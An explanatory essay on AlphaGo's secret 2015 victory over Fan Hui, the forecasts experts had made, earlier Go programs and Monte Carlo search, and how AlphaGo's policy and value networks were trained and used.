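# AlphaGo's secret 2015 win, its announcement in January 2016, and why experts were surprised

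## Go, its ranks and the programs that played it before 2014

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google. In October 2015 it won all five formal games it played in private against Fan Hui, a professional player and the European champion. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, no program had previously beaten a professional under regular tournament conditions, and the usual guess was that this would take at least another decade. DeepMind said nothing in public until 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published its paper on the program. The news surprised people who had followed the field for years. DeepMind's silence, poor forecasts and a real leap in what programs could do may each have contributed to the surprise. Separating these causes requires some knowledge of Go, how its players measure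 strength, and the programs that came before AlphaGo.

### The game and why chess methods failed at it

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid. The full-size board has 19 lines each way, which makes 361 points. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. Each player tries to surround more territory than the other. The game ends when both pass. Each player then scores one point for each location they control and one for each stone they captured, and White gets a bonus (komi, often 7.5 points) because Black moved first. Beginners often learn on a 9-by-9 board, which programmers have also used as a test bed.

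The programs that overtook humans at chess, draughts and Othello all worked in roughly the same way. The program lists its legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on for as long as time allows. It can't reach the end of the game this way, so it scores the last positions it reaches with a formula called an evaluation function. In chess, adding up each side's pieces and correcting for where they stand gives a usable score. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move.

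In Go the tree grows far too fast for this. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on a typical turn, and a Go player has about 250. Looking four moves ahead therefore means about 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Published averages differ somewhat. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Silver and colleagues, 2012) gives 37 for chess and 200 for Go, while *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) gives roughly 40 and more than 250.

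Go's size cannot fully explain why programs played it badly. On the 9-by-9 board, Go has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per turn, but *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Rémi Coulom, 2006) observed that even there chess methods had failed to produce a program stronger than experienced humans. The deeper problem was the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. A single stone is worth little in itself, so the formula has to account for which groups will survive and how a stone in one corner will affect a fight on the other side of the board a hundred moves later. A chess program can also search ahead to a quiet position, with no captures pending, before it applies its formula, but Coulom noted that most Go positions remain unsettled even when no capture is available. Gelly and colleagues reported that the best scoring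 formulas programmers had found for Go judged positions at the level of a beginner.

### Ranks, handicaps and ratings

Go players grade themselves in kyu and dan. KGS, an online Go server whose ranks became the main public record of how strong programs were, describes the usual scale on its *Rating System* page. Ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 9 dan for the strongest amateurs. Each step is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places on the board before play begins. A 3 kyu is four steps below a 2 dan (3 kyu, 2 kyu, 1 kyu, 1 dan, 2 dan), so four handicap stones should make their game even.

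Professional dan ranks are a separate scale, awarded by professional associations rather than computed by KGS. The Japanese association, the Nihon Ki-in, describes professional ranks as "incomparably stronger" than amateur ones on its *Dan and Kyu ranks* page. A professional 1 dan is stronger than nearly all amateur dan players, though a few top amateurs can compete with professionals. The professional grades are also much closer together. A 1 dan and a 9 dan are usually no more than two or three stones apart, while the same eight steps on the amateur scale would mean eight stones. A program ranked 5 dan on KGS was therefore still weaker than a professional 1 dan, and much further from a 9 dan world champion than the difference in rank numbers suggests.

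Programmers could use handicap games to measure how far their programs were behind professionals. A program that needs four stones to win half its games against a professional is about four stones weaker. A single win with four stones is much poorer evidence, and many of the programs' early wins against professionals came in single exhibition games. A rank on the KGS server was based on more games, since the server calculates the rank that makes a player's ranked results over the past 180 days most probable. But the opponents were mostly amateurs, so the rank was a better measure of a program's strength among amateurs than of how it would do against a professional.

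Researchers often prefer Elo ratings, which express a gap in strength as a share of wins. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If two players have equal ratings, the formula gives each an expected score of 0.5. A player who is 200 points ahead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 1 / 1.316, or 0.76, which means about 76 wins in 100 games. At 400 points ahead it is 0.91, and at 800 it is 0.99. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between ratings.

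KGS's *Rating System Math* uses a curve of the same shape, with ranks in place of ratings and a constant, k, that sets how much one rank is worth in wins. It treats each handicap stone as lowering White's strength by one rank. KGS acknowledges that k varies with the strength of the players and that the effect of more than a few stones is probably not linear. This makes it hard to plot several decades of computer Go on one graph, since most of the early evidence is measured in handicap stones. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) built such a graph by inferring each program's rank from its opponent and the handicap, then converting ranks to Elo with the European Go Federation's formula. The graph is useful for showing long-term progress, but a difference of a few dozen points between two programs on it probably means little.

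### Monte Carlo tree search

If nobody can write a good formula for scoring a position, a program can estimate how good the position is by playing random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, recording who won, and repeating this thousands of times. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, random games that begin with move A end in a win 73 percent of the time, and those that begin with move B only 54 percent, so A looks better. The play in these games is terrible, but a finished game of Go is easy to score, and the average separates positions that are easy to win from those that are hard to win.

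Researchers had tried random games on Go since the early 1990s. The method has an obvious flaw, which is that a move may do splendidly against random replies and lose at once to the one correct reply. Monte Carlo tree search deals with this by growing a tree of the more important moves while the sampling goes on. Each node in the tree stands for a position and stores how many simulated games have passed through it and how many of those were wins. The program repeats four steps until its time runs out:

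1. Select. From the current position, walk down the tree, taking the move with the highest score at each node, until the walk reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expand. Add a new position to the tree at that point.
3. Simulate. Play random or nearly random moves from there to the end of the game.
4. Update. Add the result to the counts of every node on the path back to the start, and discard the simulated moves.

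(Some accounts put the expansion last, which makes little difference.)

How the program scores moves in the selection step decides where it spends its effort. A well-known rule, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006 under the name UCT, is

score = W/N + C × √(ln T / N),

where N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, W is how many of them were wins, T is the number of simulations from the position as a whole, and C is a constant that the programmer tunes. The left-hand term favours moves that have done well so far, and the right-hand term favours moves that the program has hardly tried. Suppose C is 1 and there are only two moves, one with 60 wins in 100 simulations and one with 5 wins in 10. Their scores are 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19. The next simulation goes to the neglected move, although its record is worse. If it goes on losing, its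 score drops and the search turns elsewhere.

The program simulates strong replies more often than weak ones, so the averages in the tree gradually reflect sensible play instead of random play. With a large enough C, UCT eventually settles on the best move, though this may take a very long time. When time runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest win percentage, because a move that won 65,000 of 100,000 simulations is a safer choice than one that won 7 of 10.

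Coulom's 2006 work revived the field. His program, Crazy Stone, used much the same loop but allotted simulations by a different formula, according to the chance that a move was better than the current favourite. He tested it on the 9-by-9 board in matches of 100 games. Crazy Stone won 61 percent against Indigo, a program that combined random games with search in an older way. Against GNU Go, a conventional program, it won only 25 percent with four minutes per game, 32 percent with eight and 36 percent with sixteen. These samples are small, and the differences between them could be partly luck. If the gains were real, they mattered a good deal, because Crazy Stone seemed to get stronger simply by being given more time, whereas older Go programs had gained almost nothing from faster computers.

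The method carried over rather well to the full board, although Coulom had not expected it to do so directly. He had written that a search of the whole position there "does not seem reasonable". Before programs adopted the method, the strongest conventional ones were ranked 6 kyu on KGS; by the time Gelly and colleagues wrote their review, Zen was ranked 4 dan, nine ranks higher. Even so, in their survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013) still judged programs far weaker than the best humans.

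Some of the improvement after 2006 came from putting a little knowledge of Go back into the programs. MoGo, a rival of Crazy Stone, used a database of expert games to estimate how likely an expert would be to play each move. It entered these estimates in its search tree as if they were the results of simulations it had already run, so that the search tried plausible moves early. It also used small patterns of stones to guide the simulated games. But better moves in the simulations could make the program weaker, either because they took longer to compute or because more predictable play repeated the same mistake in many games, which biased the average result. DeepMind later used neural networks to supply much of this knowledge.

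### DeepMind in 2014

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy who had become a neuroscientist and then an AI researcher, headed DeepMind. Google bought the company in January 2014 (London Review of Books, 2016). Outsiders knew it mainly for software that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. A neural network received the screen image and current score, sent back joystick commands, and adjusted itself over thousands of attempts to score higher, without being given the rules. By 2015 DeepMind had applied the method to 49 Atari games, and Scientific American reported that it played some of them better than any human. This work did not involve Go, but DeepMind had some relevant expertise. David Silver, who had helped write the 2012 review of Monte Carlo tree search, became the first author of the *Nature* paper on AlphaGo.

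### Trend break, perceived jump, disclosure delay

People who call AlphaGo "sudden" may mean quite different things by it, and three terms help to keep these apart.

A trend break, also called a discontinuity, is a result well above what the earlier rate of progress would predict for its date. Its size is often measured in years, by dividing the distance between the result and the trend line by the yearly rate. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs had gained an average of 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s. At that rate, a program 420 points above the line would be five years early. The answer depends heavily on the rate chosen, and an observer in 2014 would have calculated a different rate, because this average includes AlphaGo and its successors. The rate also depends on the period measured. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates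 that programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best human, and progress over that long can be slow at some times and fast at others.

A perceived jump is a result that looks sudden to outsiders, whether or not progress was sudden for the people doing the work. If a lab's program improves by a steady 84 points a year but the lab publishes only every third year, outsiders see a jump of 252 points each time, even though the trend hasn't changed. They may also see a jump if the lab publishes everything but they don't read it. A real break in the trend might surprise hardly anyone if the lab had reported each stage along the way.

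Disclosure delay is the time between a lab obtaining a result and the public learning of it. For the Fan Hui match it was 110 days. A delay can produce a perceived jump, or make one larger, but it cannot produce a trend break, which depends on when the program reached its strength and not on when the public heard about it. If anything, a delay makes the break look slightly smaller, because someone who dates the result by its publication compares it with a later, and so higher, point on the trend line.

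## What experts expected, and what had been published, before the match

DeepMind's *Nature* paper described a win over a professional as a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. Only a handful of people had predicted when a computer would win at Go, several of them in passing, which is weak evidence of a settled opinion in the field. They also had different opponents in mind, which matters because Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional, was much easier to beat than the world champion.

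### The forecasts

Journalists in 2016 were still quoting a forecast from the summer of 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had just beaten Garry Kasparov. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of Go, said in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and perhaps longer. He did not specify which humans, but he reasoned that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. Given his field, his view of how hard Go was to program deserves no special weight. The programmers in the same article gave no dates, but they were not very hopeful. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs, The Many Faces of Go, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for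 Go". A foundation in Taipei had offered $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion, and the offer was due to expire in 2000.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years", using the brute-force search that Fotland had dismissed. He knew such forecasts could go wrong, and his article opens with Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would overtake humans at chess within ten years, which was off by thirty years.

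Hsu argued that, with pruning, the search tree for Go need not grow any faster than the one for chess. He started from an average of 200 possible moves a turn in Go. A standard shortcut called alpha-beta pruning stops examining a move once the program finds that another is better, which cuts the effective number of choices to about the square root, or 14. A second shortcut, null-move pruning, drops a line of play if one side would still be doing well after missing a turn. Together they cut the number to about the fourth root, a little under 4. A chess program with alpha-beta alone faces about 6 (the square root of 38). The Go program would still have to score positions, so Hsu proposed storing the results of local fights and reusing them until a nearby stone changed the situation.

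He expected the rest to come from faster hardware. A single modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, 480 such chips together would give at least another factor of 100, and ten years of progress in chips would give a third factor of 100. The resulting machine would be a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

Hsu got the date right, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nine years later, but his reasoning was wrong. He doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play "a significant role" in beating the best humans, according to a Wired article quoted in the blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014), but AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search along with neural networks. The mechanism he expected to succeed played no part, so his forecast is weak evidence of foresight. Hsu also had a stake in the forecast, because he was organising a student project at Microsoft Research Asia to test his design.

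Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, made one of the few forecasts based on a trend line. In 2011 he extrapolated from programs' recent progress and predicted superhuman play in four years. Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, described this forecast when he reviewed the predictions shortly after DeepMind's announcement. Brundage added that progress slowed after 2011, and that Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015.

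In the spring of 2014, a Wired reporter asked Rémi Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. Crazy Stone had just beaten Norimoto Yoda, a 9 dan professional, with four handicap stones. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said. "But I do not like to make predictions." The question was presumably about players of the same class as Yoda, who was one of Japan's best known.

Coulom was more optimistic than some of the others in the article. Will Lockhart, who had directed a documentary about Go, thought it an open question whether programs would ever succeed. The reporter suggested that ten years might be too short, and that programs might first need another invention as important as Monte Carlo tree search. One reason was a study by Michael Harré, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sydney, who had measured how well the stones near a move predict it. Moves became more predictable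 as players improved to nearly professional level, then less predictable. Harré's best guess was that professionals were responding to the rest of the board. If so, the step from amateur to professional might be different in kind from the earlier ones.

A reader of *The Mystery of Go* asked in the comments whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning on Go. He was curious how such a program would play but did not expect it to match the best existing ones. Another reader also guessed ten years, adding that the date was hard to predict because the research received so little money.

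Two months later, Jonathan Schaeffer, who had led the team that built the draughts program Chinook, was more hopeful. In a July 2014 article with colleagues, he called it plausible that a computer would beat Go's grand masters "soon". Ten years earlier he had not expected it in his lifetime. In *Superintelligence*, published the same summer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had recently been improving by about one dan a year and that, at that rate, they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

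Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, gave the shortest estimate in the year before the match. When Brundage asked him at a conference in early 2015 how long superhuman Go would take, Bowling said five years at most.

| Date | Forecaster | What the program would do | Time given | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut | Beat "humans" | 100 years or more | 2097 or later |
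| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | Play at world-champion level | Within 10 years | By 2017 |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | Play at superhuman level | 4 years | 2015 |
| Spring 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Win without a handicap, probably against a top professional | "Maybe ten years" | About 2024 |
| July 2014 | Jonathan Schaeffer | Beat Go's grand masters | "Soon" | None |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | Beat the world champion | About a decade | About 2024 |
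| Early 2015 | Michael Bowling | Play at superhuman level | 5 years at most | By 2020 |

Nobody in the table was clearly forecasting what happened in October 2015, when a program first beat Fan Hui, a professional well below the top. Most had something harder in mind, so even an accurate forecaster would have given a later date.

### Where "at least a decade away" came from

The *Nature* paper lists the Wired article among its references, and Coulom's remark is the most likely source of the phrase. If so, "maybe ten years" became at least ten, the caveat about predictions disappeared, and a question about top professionals became a statement about any professional. Coulom's estimate was also almost a year and a half old by the time of the match.

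Later accounts repeated the phrase. Atlas Obscura's *Finally, A Computer Beat a Human Champion in the Game of Go* used it in March 2016, during the match with Lee Sedol, and *Learning to Play* (2026) still reports that experts had expected grandmaster-level play to be "at least ten years away".

Brundage objected to this story before the Lee Sedol match. He knew of no rigorous attempt to survey experts about the future of computer Go, and he said the claim of a long wait arguably came from "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". He and others had said on Twitter, well before the announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic. He also cited Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for games. Champandard recalled that experts at a gathering about a year earlier had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another large company could speed up progress in Go.

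The press coverage supports the charge that forecasts were quoted selectively. Hut's forecast of a hundred years, the longest and from the person furthest from the field, appeared again in Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*. The journalist who had interviewed him in 1997 also repeated it in a 2016 article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. Atlas Obscura treated Hsu worse. It quoted his 2007 complaint that the best programs still couldn't beat good human players, but left out the next sentence of his article, which forecast a champion-level machine within ten years.

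But Brundage's examples are weak evidence, because Bowling's five-year estimate and the opinion of Champandard's colleagues became public only after the result was known, when Brundage was arguing that it was less surprising than it looked. People who had privately expected a longer wait had no reason to say so by then, though some did. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, told Smithsonian Magazine that he had expected it to take another five to ten years. Of the three forecasts published in 2014, two were for about ten years and one was for "soon". Three forecasts are too few to establish an expert consensus in either direction, but the evidence suggests that a well-informed person could reasonably have expected a wait of anything from a few years to a decade, and that hardly anyone expected a win in 2015.

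Brundage had also reviewed earlier research on technology forecasting in *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), and he argued that gut feelings about Go deserved little weight from the start, because forecasts from an explicit model usually do better. Yamashita's extrapolation fits this, but Bostrom's does not, since he also worked from a rate and still predicted a date near 2024. The observation by Champandard's colleagues may have mattered more than the forecasting method. A trend based on the work of hobbyists and small university groups could not have shown whether a large company was about to join them.

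### The public record of strength

In August 2008 MoGo beat Kim Myungwan, an 8 dan professional, with nine handicap stones. The website computer-go.info lists dozens more games from 2009 onward, and the table below includes those that best show how the handicap fell.

| Date | Program | Professional | Stones | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | MoGo | Chun Poong Jho, 8 dan | 6 | Professional |
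| July 2010 | MoGoTW | Catalin Taranu, 5 dan | 7 | Program |
| November 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 6 | Program |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 | Program |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 | Program |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 | Program |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 | Program |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 4 | Program |
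| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 3 | Professional |

Between 2008 and March 2012 the handicap in these wins fell from nine stones to four, where it stayed for three years. Programs also lost many games at four stones. Zen lost to Joanne Missingham, a 6 dan, in June 2012 and to Yoda in 2014, and in 2015 it lost twice to Ping-Chiang Chou, another 6 dan, before beating him with five stones. Programs given three stones lost in 2015 to both Cho Chikun and Miori Shimosaka, who was only a 2 dan. The University of Alberta's *AlphaGo* course notes likewise state that, before AlphaGo, top professionals could give the top programs three stones and win.

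Programs' ranks on the KGS server had followed a similar pattern. Zen, running on a 26-core machine, reached 5 dan in 2011 in games at 15 seconds a move, and Bostrom gives its rank in fast games as 6 dan in 2012. No program improved much on that in the next three years. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2014 that progress had been slower "over the past few years" after the rapid gains that followed the first Monte Carlo programs.

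Results in even games against strong amateurs were similar. In December 2010 John Tromp, a 2 dan amateur, settled a $1,000 bet by beating Many Faces of Go 4–0. He lost a rerun against Zen 3–1 in January 2012. But Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6 dan amateur from Germany, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen by the same score in 2015.

The record has weaknesses besides its reliance on single exhibition games. The programs ran on very different hardware, from two-core laptops to clusters with hundreds of processors. A person who knows a program well can also do far better against it than their rank suggests. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu amateur who had studied the weaknesses of the program HandTalk, gave it 20 stones and won. Young trainee professionals who had hardly played it before had lost to it when giving 13. Monte Carlo programs are harder to exploit because their play is partly random,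 so the record from 2008 onwards is more reliable than the earlier one. Grace also reports Fotland's warning that estimates from before programs played on KGS are poor because the programs seldom entered tournaments with humans.

On the small 9-by-9 board, the best programs were about level with the best humans by 2014. Fan Hui had lost an even game to MoGo on that board at the French championship in August 2009, though he won the other two. In the game he lost, he repeated his moves from the previous game until move 13, then tried to improve on his earlier play.

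The same website suggests a rough way of working out how far the programs were behind Fan Hui on the full board. To draw its graphs, computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* makes three assumptions besides the usual one stone per amateur grade:

- One professional grade is worth a third of a stone.
- A professional 1 dan equals an amateur of 6⅓ dan, and a professional 9 dan equals an amateur 9 dan.
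- A handicap of n stones is worth n − ½ grades.

A program that wins half its games against 9 dan professionals when given a four-stone handicap is then 9 − 3½ = 5½ dan on the amateur scale. Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan, is 6⅔ dan on the same scale. The best public programs were therefore a little over one grade weaker than Fan Hui and three and a half grades weaker than the top professionals.

These figures are crude, since professional ranks of the same name vary in strength and four stones was at the optimistic end of the record, but they make the ten-year forecasts look odd. At Bostrom's rate of one dan a year, programs would have caught up with Fan Hui in little more than a year and with the top professionals in about four. Ten years makes sense only if the last few stones were going to take much longer than the earlier ones. The three years without progress were some evidence for that,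 and so, perhaps, was Harré's finding about professional moves. But in the autumn of 2015, anyone who relied on the slowdown would have had to ignore a good deal of newer research.

### Neural networks that predict moves

In December 2014, two groups published the same idea. Each trained a neural network to guess which move a strong player would make in a given Go position. In AlphaGo's terminology, this is a policy network, which gives a probability for each possible move.

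Both groups used convolutional networks, the type that had transformed image recognition two years earlier. The network receives the board as a grid of numbers. Its first layer passes a set of small filters over the grid, and each filter responds to a particular local arrangement of stones wherever it occurs. Each later layer does the same with the output of the layer before it, so it takes in a wider area of the board, and the final layer gives a probability for every point. Researchers train the network on positions from strong players' games, using an algorithm that adjusts the filters to make the players' moves more probable. They then test it on games left out of the training and count how often the move it rates most probable is the one the player made. A high score does not guarantee strong play, because one terrible move can lose an otherwise excellent game.

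Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey of the University of Edinburgh published *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*. They used an eight-layer network with the board's symmetry built in, so that it did not have to relearn each pattern for every rotation and reflection. It predicted the expert's move 41 percent of the time on one collection of games and 44 percent on another. When it played its first choice every turn, without any search, it won 86 percent of its games against GNU Go, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

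DeepMind's version appeared later that month in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver. Their network had twelve layers and predicted the expert's move 55 percent of the time, about as often as a 6 dan amateur would. It beat GNU Go in 97 percent of games, again without search. It also played about as well as a Monte Carlo program that simulated a million positions per move.

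GNU Go was a weak opponent by 2014, so the two percentages are more useful for comparing the networks with each other. By the Elo formula, scoring 86 percent implies a lead of about 315 points over the opponent, and scoring 97 percent implies about 600. If the two groups used similar settings for GNU Go, DeepMind's network was nearly 300 points stronger than the Edinburgh one. The comparison with the Monte Carlo program was more striking because all the best programs had depended on search for eight years, and now a network that processed each position only once before picking a move did about as well as a respectable search program.

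In January 2016 Google Research's announcement, *AlphaGo*, reported that AlphaGo's policy network predicted 57 percent of human moves and that the previous record was 44 percent. It left out a paper that DeepMind's own researchers had published thirteen months earlier, which reported 55 percent. Compared with that result, the improvement on this measure was two percentage points rather than thirteen.

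Some people did expect neural networks to succeed at Go. MIT Technology Review covered the Edinburgh paper in December 2014 under a headline that began "Why Neural Networks Look Set to Thrash the Best Human Go Players". Computer-go.info dates programmers' interest in these networks to late 2014. On 3 and 4 October 2015, the weekend before the match with Fan Hui began, a new program called nlp took third place at a tournament in Japan. According to computer-go.info's report, *2015 CGF Open*, nlp used a deep convolutional network and always played its first choice.

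Facebook made its work on computer Go public in November 2015, when Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu published *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui, but the public did not know it. Tian and Zhu trained their network, darkforest, to predict the next few moves instead of only the next one, so that it would plan further ahead. It matched the expert's move about 57 percent of the time, the same as AlphaGo's network. An improved version ranked 3 dan on KGS without using search. Tian and Zhu estimated that the Edinburgh network would have ranked around 4 or 5 kyu, so network-only play had improved by about seven ranks in less than a year.

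Tian and Zhu then added Monte Carlo tree search. By January 2016 this version, darkfmcts3, held a stable 5 dan on KGS, two or three ranks higher than Facebook's program had been a few months earlier and about level with programs developed over many years. It came third in the January KGS tournament, and Tian and Zhu wrote that it would have beaten a version of Zen but for a glitch. That same month Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen that reportedly also used neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan. After three years of almost no progress, the public programs were improving again, and they would have continued to improve without AlphaGo.

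A careful outsider in the autumn of 2015 could therefore reasonably have expected a program to beat a professional like Fan Hui within perhaps a year or two. Search programs were already strong amateurs, and the new networks were good at picking out the moves worth searching, which those programs did badly. Facebook had also shown how quickly a very small team could combine the two. There was less reason to expect an early win over the world champion. A network that predicts moves does not estimate who is winning, and the public programs still judged positions by playing them out at random or nearly at random. Nobody outside DeepMind had shown that a neural network could judge positions well on the full board.

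## How the AlphaGo of October 2015 worked

Unlike the public programs, AlphaGo had a neural network that estimated who was winning on the full-size board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, DeepMind's 2016 *Nature* paper by Silver, Huang and colleagues, describes the design. Policy networks suggested moves, a value network evaluated positions, and a Monte Carlo tree search used both to choose a move. DeepMind later called this version AlphaGo Fan, after its opponent, Fan Hui.

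Before the match, the team trained a policy network to predict human moves, improved a copy of it through self-play, and then used that copy to generate training data for the value network.

### Learning from human games

The first stage was a larger version of the move-prediction work from December 2014. The data came from about 160,000 games on the KGS server between players with KGS ranks of 6 to 9 dan, mainly strong amateurs. The games contained about 29 million positions, each paired with the move the player made. The team kept one million positions for testing and trained the network on the rest.

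The network had 13 layers and received each position as a stack of 48 grids. Some grids showed where the stones were. Others contained facts that a program can work out from the rules, such as how many liberties a group has, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a ladder works. (In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, often across the board. Starting one that fails is usually a disaster.) This added knowledge of Go helped a little, raising the network's accuracy at predicting the human move from 55 percent with only the stones and the recent moves to 57 percent.

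Training used a simple rule. Let s be a position, a the move that the human played, and p(a|s) the probability that the network gives to this move. Each step changes the network's adjustable numbers, written together as σ, by

Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂σ.

The right-hand side is the direction of change that raises the logarithm of the probability of the human's move fastest, so each step makes that move a little more probable. The team ran 340 million steps over three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once.

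The finished network needed about 3 milliseconds per position. That was fast enough to suggest moves in a search tree but much too slow for rollouts, the simulated games that Monte Carlo programs play to the end. With 200 moves left in a game, the network would take 0.6 seconds to finish it once, and a search needs thousands of rollouts.

The team therefore trained a second, much cruder predictor, the fast rollout policy, on human moves. It relied mostly on small patterns of stones around a candidate move, as older Go programs had done. According to *Learning to Play*, it predicted only 24 percent of human moves but took 2 microseconds to choose one, 1,500 times as fast as the network. At that speed, 200 moves take 0.4 milliseconds.

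### Improvement by self-play

A network trained to predict human moves also copies human mistakes, because the training rule does not depend on who won the game. In the second stage, the team instead trained a copy of the policy network to win by having it play against earlier versions of itself. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) describes the pool of opponents, which at first contained only the original network and grew during training. The program chose opponents from the pool at random so that the network would not learn only to beat one opponent.

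Each game had a result z, which was +1 if the network in training won and −1 if it lost. The rule for adjusting the network, whose numbers are now called ρ, was

Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ.

This is the earlier rule multiplied by z, and a is now the network's own move. The rule makes every move the network played more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. This is crude, since a won game may contain dozens of bad moves and the rule makes them all more probable. It works only because good moves occur more often in wins than in losses, and the difference adds up over enough games. The method is called REINFORCE and dates from the early 1990s.

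The networks played these games without any search, which made them cheap. In one day on 50 GPUs the team ran 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games. (The announcement by Google Research spoke only of "thousands of games".)

The improved network won more than 80 percent of its games against the original. It also won 85 percent against Pachi, a strong open-source Monte Carlo program that ran 100,000 simulations for each move. The network chose each move from the current position alone, without any search.

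Accounts of AlphaGo often compare this 85 percent with the 11 percent that a network trained only on human games scored against Pachi. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* attributes the 11 percent to AlphaGo's own first network, but this is hard to reconcile with the other results. By the Elo formula, going from 11 to 85 percent against the same opponent is a gain of about 660 points, while winning 80 percent head to head implies a lead of only about 240. Elo differences between programs do not always add up, but this gap is large. The 11 percent more likely belongs to an earlier, weaker network, in which case the comparison exaggerates what self-play achieved.

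### The value network

The third stage trained a network to estimate the winner from a position. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), which interprets game programs in terms of economic models, reports that people in computer Go had thought this impossible.

The value network was almost the same as the policy network inside. It had slightly more layers, one more input grid, and a single number as its output instead of a probability for each point. The output, v, runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training reduces the squared error

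(z − v)²,

where z is again the actual result of the game. If players win 70 percent of games from positions of a certain kind, the value of v that makes the average error smallest is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The network therefore learns the average result, and (v + 1)/2 turns it back into a chance of winning, here 70 percent.

The team tried training the network on the human games it already had, but the network memorised who had won each game. The 29 million positions came from only 160,000 games, so about 180 positions shared each result, and successive positions differed by a single stone. A network with millions of adjustable numbers can reduce its error on such data by recognising the game instead of judging the position, which doesn't help in a game it has never seen.

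To solve this, the team had the improved policy network play 30 million new games against itself and took only one position from each. Each position then had its own result, so recognising a game no longer helped the value network predict the result. The number of independent results rose from 160,000 to 30 million, although the number of positions hardly changed. Training the value network on these positions took one week on 50 GPUs.

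There were nowhere near 30 million recorded games between strong human players, so the data came from self-play. This required a player strong enough for the results to be meaningful and fast enough to finish so many games, so the value network had to be trained last. Because it learned from these games, the value network estimates who would win if the improved policy network played both sides from a given position, which is a useful guide to who would win with perfect play but not the same thing.

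In DeepMind's comparison, the value network predicted the results of games more accurately than rollouts with the fast policy did.

### Choosing a move

During a game, the networks no longer learned. AlphaGo ran a Monte Carlo tree search with the usual four steps. The networks changed two of them: selecting a path and evaluating the position at its end.

The UCT rule described earlier starts out treating all legal moves alike, so it has to try every one of some 250 moves before it can favour any. AlphaGo used a variant called P-UCT, in which the policy network directs the search from the start. At each position on the way down the tree, the program takes the move with the highest

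score = Q + C × P × √T / (1 + N).

Q is the average value of the simulations that have passed through the move, and P is the probability that the policy network gives the move. As in UCT, N is the number of simulations of this move, T is the number for all moves from the position, and C is a constant. The second term is large for moves that have a high P and that the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as N grows. Q therefore matters more as the search goes on, and the search rarely chooses a move that began with a high P but keeps leading to bad positions.

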